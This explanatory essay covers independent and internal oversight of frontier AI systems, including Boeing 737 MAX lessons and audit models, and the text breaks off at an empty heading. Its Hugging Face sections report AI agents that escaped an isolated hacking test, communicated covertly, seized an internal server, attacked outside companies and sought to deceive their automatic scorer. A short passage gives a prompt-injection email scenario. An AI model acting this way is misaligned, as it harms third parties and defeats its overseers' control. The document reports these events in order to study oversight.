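# Independent oversight of powerful AI systems and who should anticipate their problems before deployment

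## What are independent oversight and "what if" analysis?

Independent oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the examination of that system and its maker by people who can report unfavourable findings without the approval of those who build or sell it. "What if" analysis is a structured exercise in which people suppose that something has gone wrong, then work out what would follow and what would prevent or reveal it. Both practices are older than AI. Building inspectors and bank supervisors practise oversight, and safety engineers have long worked through imagined failures before a plant or an aircraft goes into service. The debate about applying these practices to AI centres on frontier systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems up to a year behind the state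 of the art. Outsiders can see little of how companies build, test and protect frontier systems.

In AI policy, "oversight" often refers more narrowly to a person who reviews a system's outputs and can overrule them, such as a caseworker who signs off on an algorithm's decision about a benefit claim. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes rules requiring such oversight as a centrepiece of efforts to regulate governments' algorithms, and argues for institutions that review an algorithm before an agency adopts it. The caseworker sees one decision at a time and usually has no say in whether the agency should have bought the algorithm, a question that independent overseers can examine.

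However, they do not run the system. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the words "oversight" and "control" and found that the two were badly confused. They define control as the operational measures that stop a failure before or during use, such as a hard limit on what a machine may do. Oversight is either a governance function or a review after the fact, and it involves detecting failures, correcting them and creating incentives to avoid future ones. Under these definitions, red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, is oversight, while the repair that follows is control. So when an overseer finds a dangerous flaw, someone with control still has to act on the finding to prevent a failure. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the boundary depends partly on how one defines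 the system. For example, an inspector at the end of a production line can be considered either an overseer of the line or a component of it.

### Four activities under one name

Discussions of AI oversight tend to run together four kinds of work that have different objects and call for different skills.

Evaluating a model means giving it tasks and measuring what it does, such as whether it can write working attack code or how often it gives false medical information. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models this way before release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems the two bodies found.

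Auditing a company means checking its claims and practices against a stated standard and reporting a conclusion. An auditor may use model evaluations, but also reads governance records, interviews staff and verifies particular claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. Brundage and colleagues insist that audits cover the whole company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, where someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model can do well on every test of its behaviour while the company's security is too weak to stop a thief from copying the model.

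Monitoring means watching a system in use. Developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it, so an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues estimate. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding be withdrawn automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Automated checks would track the parts that change quickly, while auditors would visit periodically to assess slower-changing matters such as a company's safety culture.

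An incident investigation starts from a harm or near miss and works backwards to its causes. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, takes aviation as its model. Flight recorders supply data, but the paper stresses that human investigators gather testimony and physical evidence, interpret it alongside the recordings and decide what has to change. The paper found that robotics and AI had neither a standard recorder nor an established procedure for investigating accidents.

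The differences matter when a company announces that outsiders have tested its product. At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI sorted the company's outside work into three kinds, according to Ruth Appel's account on Freedom to Tinker. Recruited red-teamers looked for new risks, some outsiders assessed a specialist area, as AI safety institutes do, and others researched better evaluation methods. All of this work is useful, but none of it is an audit of OpenAI. A reader who sees only "external evaluation" cannot tell which kind took place, and many speakers at the workshop wanted shared terminology for much the same reason.

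### Independent and qualified

Auditors in many industries sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. A second-party check comes from someone who does business with the organisation. In manufacturing this is typically a customer inspecting a supplier, while writers on algorithms often use the term for a consultant hired by the developer. A third-party check comes from someone with no stake in the result. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) classes first-party audits as internal and second- and third-party audits as external.

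These labels are only a rough guide to independence. Internal oversight, by staff or board members outside the team that builds and ships the system, is first-party by definition, yet a safety team that can take bad news to the board over the product team's objections has some independence, while a consultant whose client can suppress the report has very little. The categories are even less clear for frontier AI, because outside evaluators usually get non-public access through individually negotiated contracts with the developer, and some, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the company.

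Independence also doesn't guarantee that an overseer will notice a problem. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* lists lack of competence and wrong incentives as separate failings, which is helpful because they need different remedies. Changing how an overseer is paid, for example, won't teach her to read a training log. The word "qualified" therefore adds something to "independent", and seems to mean having competence, access and authority.

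Manheim and Homewood hold that a competent overseer has to understand a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to different kinds of change. Instruments help, as a speedometer helps a driver who would otherwise guess at the speed. Third parties tend to be weakest on access. Brundage and colleagues describe a common problem in which company staff can see the evidence but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict cannot see enough to judge the risk.

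An overseer's need for authority is easier to overlook. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) advises organisations that deploy AI agents to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and domain expertise to intervene, and to require access to records relevant to incidents. *Beyond Automation*, on AI in medicine, cites Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, which similarly calls for overseers with competence, training, authority and support. It warns that a doctor without these can end up merely confirming the machine's output. Both works concern people who supervise a system in daily use. An outside evaluator's position is different, but she too has to contradict a party that knows more than she does. If she cannot insist on seeing a log or having more time, she is likely to end up confirming what the developer has told her.

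### Shneiderman's three stages

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studies how people use computers, offered an early and still useful plan for organising such work. His opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (Shneiderman, 2016), began with a recent driverless-car crash and the spread of algorithms into services such as healthcare and financial trading. He proposed oversight at three points.

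*Review of plans* comes before anyone uses the algorithm. The developer would file an algorithm impact statement, answering standard questions about who has a stake in the system and how it might affect them. On the radio programme Science Friday (*Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, 2017), Shneiderman compared this to a zoning board reviewing the plans for a house before construction starts.

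*Continuous monitoring* takes place while the system is in use. Inspectors would work inside the organisation and rotate between postings so that they did not grow too close to the people they inspect. Shneiderman's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), give the US Federal Reserve as an existing example.

A National Algorithms Safety Board would carry out *analysis after failures*. It would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, is independent of other government agencies and publishes its reports. The NTSB issues recommendations but does not regulate. Shneiderman wanted the new board to have enough power to investigate properly, possibly including the power to subpoena evidence. On the radio, he left open whether anyone would have to follow its recommendations.

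He later widened the scheme. A version from Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Lab (2020) places engineering practices such as audit trails at the team level, internal review boards and near-miss reporting at the organisation level, and regulators, accounting firms and insurers at the industry level. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, Shneiderman (2023) still argued for the board, and asked whether existing agencies might do the job instead.

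These analogies may carry over to AI only in part. A zoning board works from building codes that societies agreed on over many years. Shneiderman expected comparable rules for algorithms to take a decade or more, and Falco and colleagues noted that nobody had yet written such specifications for highly automated systems. Crash investigation improves safety only if designers learn from it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers have yet to learn several lessons from earlier disasters, including the need to trace who is responsible for which requirement.

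The missing building code is the more serious gap, and it explains why oversight and anticipation belong together. A reviewer of plans can only examine failures that someone has imagined. For a house, the code already covers many of these, because earlier generations watched staircases burn and wrote rules about staircases. For a new AI system, the reviewer has an impact statement, which will omit any failure its writers didn't think of. Falco and colleagues warn that developers and operators may unintentionally overlook some risks, and want assessments to cover the full range of people a system might affect.

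Even the later stages of oversight depend on foresight. Somebody has to decide in advance what a recorder will record, and Falco and colleagues would base that choice on the failures each industry considers likely or severe. If nobody foresaw an accident, its investigators may find that the data they need was never recorded. Foresight also needs independent oversight, because a developer can foresee a failure, privately decide it is too unlikely to matter, and release the system. An independent reviewer can challenge that decision, provided the reviewer learns of it.

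### What a "what if" analysis involves

In the house example, suppose a fire starts in the kitchen at night. The only staircase runs past the kitchen door, so the people asleep upstairs cannot get out. A window large enough to climb through would give them another way out, and a smoke alarm would wake them while the stairs were still passable. This is a small but complete "what if" analysis. The staircase beside the kitchen is the *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The chain of events from the fire to the trapped sleepers is the *scenario*, which has to be detailed enough to test or plan against. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that reads a company's email. What if an incoming message contains instructions, and the agent obeys them and sends confidential files to a stranger? A limit on whom the agent may write to would prevent the harm,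 and a log of sent messages would reveal it.

Safety engineers have several named methods for systematic "what if" analysis, and existing standards generally rank the resulting harms by probability and severity. It is often unclear what states a highly automated system can get into, so even a long list of scenarios can't be assumed complete. For this reason, Falco and colleagues turn to stress tests alongside formal proofs of safety.

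### Where a check can fall

Overseers can examine a frontier system at several stages, because there is no single point at which it is finished. The developer first trains a model on very large amounts of data, then trains it further to shape its behaviour. Overseers can review the plans before training starts and test intermediate versions during it. The company's own staff usually use the model next, perhaps to write software or do research. The developer then releases it to selected customers or to the public, and by then the model is part of a larger system of filters, instructions and connected tools that needs testing as a whole. The developer keeps changing the system after release. A new tool can give an old model abilities that nobody tested, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want new reviews after major changes and serious incidents, in addition to regular ones.

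This sequence makes the phrase "before deployment" ambiguous. Deployment means putting a system to real use, and Brundage and colleagues include use by a developer's own staff. They point out that a model can cause harm without ever appearing in a product, and that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only. Yet people often say "pre-deployment testing" when they mean testing before public release. A company could keep a promise to test in that narrower sense even if its engineers had already relied on the untested system for some time.

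The timing of a check matters most when mistakes are hard to reverse. If a company keeps a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that the model runs on) on its own machines, it can withdraw or repair the model after a check finds a fault. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the company can't correct every copy if a later check finds a fault.

Some faults get past all of these checks for a long time. A *delayed failure* has a cause that is present at deployment, but its harm appears, or people recognise it, only much later. This excludes faults introduced by later updates. Shneiderman told Science Friday that car airbags save about 2,500 lives a year in the United States, but that the early designs killed children and others until manufacturers improved them. An airbag that inflated hard enough to catch a grown man could kill a small child in the front seat. The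 cars already had this defect when they were sold, but it became clear only after crashes with children on board.

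## Why not let developers check their own systems?

A developer is in many ways well placed to check its own system. Its engineers know how they trained the model, can read every log, and can start repairing a fault on the day they find it, whereas an outsider has to ask for all of this. Advocates of independent oversight therefore have to show that self-checking fails in ways that diligence alone could not correct. Their case rests on four claims, about incentives, hidden information, shared blind spots and trust, which do not all support the same conclusion.

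A developer collects much of the gain from releasing a system early, while many of the people a bad release would harm have no part in the decision. This can distort even honest decisions, because test results are often ambiguous, and the people who decide whether an ambiguous result justifies a delay bear all the losses from the delay but only some of the losses from a mistake. Lawsuits and lost customers can shift some of the harm back to the developer, and a developer that had to pay for all the damage would arguably need no overseer to make it careful. Taken alone, the point about incentives therefore supports stricter liability at least as much as oversight. But liability has limits, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and people who sue have to prove what caused the harm, often from records the company holds.

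The case for oversight is stronger when developers hold information that the public lacks. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows under what conditions a company ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. They argue that publishing more would not solve this, because much of the relevant detail should stay confidential and takes an expert to interpret. The remaining option is for a reviewer to examine the private evidence and publish a conclusion, much as a financial auditor does. Several of the researchers work for organisations that carry out or promote such reviews, so they have an interest in this remedy, but the reasoning is sound. It is probably the strongest part of the argument, because it applies even to an entirely honest developer.

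The claim about blind spots is weaker than it first appears. A newcomer may question assumptions that people who build a system together tend to share, but people who work apart can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran a million tests on each. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. An AI evaluator who trained in the same field as the developer's staff and uses the same tests could easily share their assumptions. Blind spots are therefore a reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds and methods, and working for a different employer doesn't guarantee either.

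Finally, a promise that nobody can verify is of little use to a hospital or an insurer deciding whether to rely on a system, even if the promise is true. This hurts careful developers most, because they cannot distinguish themselves from careless ones who promise the same things. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues expect audits to let people invest in and adopt AI with more confidence. But audits can also lead people to trust unsafe systems, because careless companies that want the same trust have a motive to look for lenient auditors.

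### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of a manufacturer checking its own product on a regulator's behalf is the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

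American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to appoint a manufacturer's employees to check, on the agency's behalf, that a design meets the safety rules. These employees stay on the manufacturer's payroll. As certification of the 737 MAX went on, the FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing employees in this role, eventually including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

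The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation authorities that the FAA convened, later found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. Boeing had made the function much more powerful during development and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA received information about it in fragments, through groups that lacked complete information.

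In its 2019 safety recommendations, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had wrongly assumed pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement within seconds. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but left out the alarms and conflicting readings that a failed sensor would cause at the same time.

Some people at Boeing had reason to doubt that assumption. According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to such a movement and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39 per cent of the responding appointees perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent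 worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The 737 MAX failure fits the argument for independence well because it combined a conflict of interest, hidden information and a shared assumption about pilots. But one failure does not show that self-checking usually fails. The inquiries examined this aircraft because it crashed, and the FAA had delegated such checks for decades while flying became very safe. Congress took a moderate course in its reform law of December 2020, which kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over individual appointees and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

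The parallel with AI is imperfect in two ways. First, Boeing's appointees acted for a regulator that had written rules, had to certify the aircraft and could ground it afterwards. In the United States, no agency certifies frontier models before use, so a developer's testers usually do not act for a regulator, and the developer has more freedom in this respect than Boeing had. Second, engineers had designed MCAS and could describe it in a page or two, so fuller disclosure would have helped the regulator a great deal. A model's behaviour emerges from training, and its developer may not be able to describe it that way, so an overseer has to investigate the model as well as read what the developer discloses.

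### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the test environment to isolate them, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do.

The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out from start to finish. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agents.

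OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report on the incident. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research infrastructure, but staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to identify its own agents, and did so only after they had also attacked OpenAI.

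OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI shut the server down, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Its incident response leaders did not yet realize that the agents were communicating or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings.

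This history complicates the argument from hidden information. OpenAI had evidence that outsiders lacked, but it did not reach the people inside OpenAI who could have used it. Hugging Face, which had no access to OpenAI, saw the attack but could not tell who was behind it. Identifying the agents required records from both companies. An independent overseer might have helped in June, but only if it could see the alert and had enough authority to halt the run. OpenAI's account does not explain why the on-call staff thought it was safe to continue, so blaming commercial pressure would be a guess.

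The model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check limited to public releases would not have covered it.

### What the outside investigators could do

To study the agents' behaviour, OpenAI brought in METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

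OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, the reasoning behind it and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI requested one of the seven, which asked whether the test's design had contributed. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security damage extended, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's investigation and repair plans were sound.

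The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the prototype, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers as well. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

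They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR's team concluded that the agents could already produce passing answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Media accounts had instead described an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's answers, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' motive.

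The return visits gave the investigators much better evidence. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. If they had kept to the planned two days, they would have based their conclusions on the smaller selection.

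METR acknowledges that its investigation still had weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read most of them, and the agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also lacked records of a small part of the attackers' activity.

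OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In a footnote, it adds that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its substantive findings.

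That footnote is probably the best evidence in the episode about oversight by invitation. The investigators reached their own conclusions, and nothing suggests that they suppressed any. But they knew that the next investigation would depend on a company's goodwill, and they say this influenced them. METR had already proposed stronger oversight. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

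### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office as calling the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", given a testing environment the office describes as flawed and lacking proper oversight. Bonta also claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

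No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the company's efforts since the incident extensive and transparent. He has also pointed to the technical report, the separate independent report and stronger safeguards.

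The independent report does little to settle the dispute, because its terms excluded the safeguards and the handling of the incident, the subjects of California's complaint. OpenAI's admission about the early signals somewhat supports the claim that staff could have acted sooner. It is harder to say whether anyone could have foreseen the attack itself, since OpenAI maintains that the agents exploited a vulnerability nobody knew about.

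The state can issue subpoenas, which METR could not, but it alleges that these have produced little so far. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to a passage first reported by CyberScoop and repeated in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If that is accurate, METR's team saw far more of the raw evidence in six days, by agreement, than the state has obtained through subpoenas. Shneiderman thought a safety board might need subpoena power, and it might, but it would also need people who know which logs to request and a company that has to hand them over promptly.

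### Objections to outside checking

Even well-designed outside checks take time, and every additional person who sees a secret could leak it. Critics also object that outsiders lack expertise and that their approval gives the public false confidence. Good design can mostly solve these two problems, but not completely.

Internal oversight can also cause delays. A company that pauses for a review may fall behind a rival that does not, and people who would have benefited from the system have to wait. But skipping a check may not save time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its infrastructure, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. Halting one test run in June would have been much less disruptive. This comparison relies on hindsight, however, because many alerts turn out to be harmless and a company that stopped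 for all of them would get little done. Deciding whether pauses are worthwhile requires weighing the total harm they cause against the harm they prevent, and a handful of incidents is too few to estimate either. Reviewers who follow a project from the beginning should need less time at the end than reviewers who arrive the week before release.

The objection about *secrets* is strongest for the model's weights and details of its security, where a single leak could do lasting damage. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their networks. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's team worked on site under similar arrangements. These measures reduce the risk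 but do not remove it, so overseers should have a reason for each secret they ask to see. The objection also does harm when companies overuse it. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and readers outside the company cannot tell how much of that material was commercially valuable.

*Expertise* is a more tractable problem. The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for its developer, and METR's investigators relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how their data was produced. Yet building a system and finding its faults are different skills, and three visitors asking new questions still produced a better account of the agents' motives than the one in circulation. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors who lack some specialism subcontract or form consortia. The Boeing inquiries point to a danger in relying on the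 developer instead. The FAA depended on the manufacturer's expertise until it could no longer judge for itself what its delegates were doing. A shortage of outside experts is therefore a good reason to train more of them and to begin with narrow tasks, but not to leave all the judging to the developer.

The worry that *approval lulls the public* is the most serious of these objections, because it implies that a weak check could be worse than none. Airlines and passengers trusted the 737 MAX partly because the FAA had certified it, and presumably few of them knew how much of the certification work Boeing's own employees had done. People can also be lulled by a developer's assurances about its own product, but they are more likely to discount them. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors label each conclusion with one of four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily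 on what the company provides, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now and place the best current practice at the lowest. These labels would help insurers and regulators, but they would probably help the public less, because people may hear only that independent experts have examined the system. Someone who read OpenAI's reply to California without seeing the list of questions that METR had agreed not to ask might get the same impression.

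## Can oversight inside the company be enough?

When a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, only OpenAI's own staff could stop the test run. Outside evaluators come by appointment, so in the first hours of an incident a developer relies on its own employees. Whether they can overrule colleagues who want to continue depends on how the company has set up its internal checks.

### The three lines model

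Many large companies manage risk with the three lines model, which divides responsibility among the teams that create a risk, specialists who set limits and challenge those teams, and internal auditors who report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could adopt this model.

If a model may be able to write working attack code, the researcher who leads the project *owns the risk*. She has to find out what the model can do, add safeguards and report how much danger remains. Her managers share the responsibility, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's responsibility among several people, because that dilutes it.

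*Risk specialists*, including lawyers and security staff, write the rules the project must follow, such as how well a model may score on hacking tests before it needs stronger safeguards. They help the project leader apply the rules and should challenge her if her tests look too easy. But they are still part of management. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the standard version of this oversight model, acknowledged in the edition it used until July 2026 that such specialists are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to.

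*Internal auditors* examine whether the hacking tests measure what the specialists think they measure, and whether people follow the rules. They neither build the AI system nor set its limits. They report directly to the board, whose outside directors work part-time and otherwise rely on what the executives tell them. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit advises the board on how far to trust that report.

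The arrangement became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those familiar with it said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. A small study of German multinationals found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But an audit might reassure managers without reducing the risk.

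Critics say specialists tend to grow close to the people they should restrain, often know less about the work, and may not realise they see only what the project team chooses to show them. Extra layers of checking can also leave everyone thinking somebody else is in charge. A clearer division of responsibility might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, but only if someone had been assigned to connect the early warnings.

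The IIA revised its Three Lines Model in July 2026, though *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is unchanged. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) now address boards first, and reaffirm that a head of audit who takes on risk-management duties needs safeguards for the auditors' independence. Maintaining that independence is likely to be difficult at a young AI company, where the few people qualified to audit the safety rules may have written them.

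### What internal auditors would do at an AI developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan. In December 2025 they found that developers commissioned outside tests of particular models and held security certificates, but found little evidence that anyone checked a company's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a reason to fill this gap. Under the code, they should make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Internal audit is one way to do this.

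Gomez and colleagues divide the auditors' work into three levels. Auditors at the *model* level check whether the hacking tests reveal what the model can do and whether its filters hold up against determined users. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce experts, and the findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditors at the level of the surrounding *systems* check whether monitoring would detect an attack and whether staff could stop it. Ordinary security auditors already know how to do much of this.

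Audits of *governance* examine who may approve a release, what those people knew when they approved it and who can overrule them. They are the cheapest kind of audit, and their findings stay valid longest because these arrangements change slowly. They are also the easiest for an unsafe company to pass. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written risk registers and incident policies, but attackers exploited a known vulnerability that it had failed to patch. An auditor who had read only the policies would have missed the unpatched vulnerability. Gomez and colleagues therefore think it is most valuable to combine the levels of audit, although this costs more in total. Their illustrative plan sets aside 100 days for auditing a developer's hacking tests, 100 for its filters and 80 for its response to incidents.

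A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees learn how the company really works and can handle secrets within its existing security, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may also want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. The head proposes an audit plan, the board approves it, and the results go to the board.

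Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that major AI releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a yearly audit could easily describe a model the company has already replaced. Quarterly audits would keep the findings more current but take safety staff away from their work. As a compromise, the paper proposes reviewing governance annually, checking the fastest-moving risks more often, and automating checks on things like system logs. When something unexpected happens, auditors can carry out a quick review in six to eight weeks. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so even a quick review can't replace an on-call engineer with the authority to stop a test.

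### What an internal overseer needs

An internal overseer first needs technical skill, and Schuett sees few candidates who know both auditing and frontier AI. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing. A developer could also recruit from its own safety team, but the recruit could then be examining safeguards she helped design. Under the IIA's rules, auditors decline to vouch for work they were recently responsible for.

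She also needs *access without asking the product team*. The IIA calls for unfettered access to people, resources and data. In practice, an auditor should be able to open the logs herself, without having to request an extract from the team she is auditing. METR, as an outsider, had to start from transcripts that OpenAI had selected, but an employee has less excuse for accepting such a selection.

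*Protected pay and tenure* matter because the overseer may have to bring bad news to people who control her career. Under the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the head of audit. Gomez and colleagues add that auditors' incentives should not depend on developing or releasing models. That is difficult at a company that pays its staff partly in shares, because auditors who hold shares gain financially from successful releases. Paying auditors entirely in cash would remove much of this conflict of interest, but it might make good auditors harder to recruit.

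Finally, somebody needs the *power to delay a release*. This should probably be a senior risk specialist or a committee of the board, provided the auditor can meet the board without executives present. If the auditor held the power herself, she would be auditing her own management decisions. No one person has to meet every condition, but a company that leaves one out weakens the others, since a committee with a veto is of little use if nobody brings it the evidence.

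### How three developers compare

OpenAI has a strong formal check on model releases. When California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, California's terms gave the board-level Safety and Security Committee the authority to halt a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was to sit on the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit but not on the board of the business. The committee still existed in October 2026, as did a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, the staff group gives advice, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision.

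The people who supply the evidence have had less stable positions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that two successive heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, left the post within about a year. OpenAI told the publication in 2025 that leaders of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation can stop a leader from growing too comfortable with the people she reviews, but it also gives her a reason to avoid upsetting them if she expects to work for them the next year.

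Anthropic's policy in 2025 relied on a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to approve certain decisions to train or deploy models and tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in 2024. He has the technical skill and access for the role, but as chief science officer he shares responsibility for the work he reviews. Another check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, but a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

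The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned reviews to internal councils, including one led by the co-founder Shane Legg. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, also has a professional internal audit department. Schuett observed in 2022 that such departments at large technology companies often neglected the risks AI poses to society, and he suggested assigning some of their auditors to those risks. Alphabet could do this more easily than a younger company could set up an audit department.

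These developers have thought more about who may stop a release than about protecting the person who says it should stop. Even formal power can fail when people try to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because some directors felt he had withheld information from them. After protests from staff and the public, he returned and most of those directors left. Schuett cautions that it is difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed. An audit might have given the directors documented findings to cite, but it could not have made employees side with them.

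### Stopping a release and changing a rule

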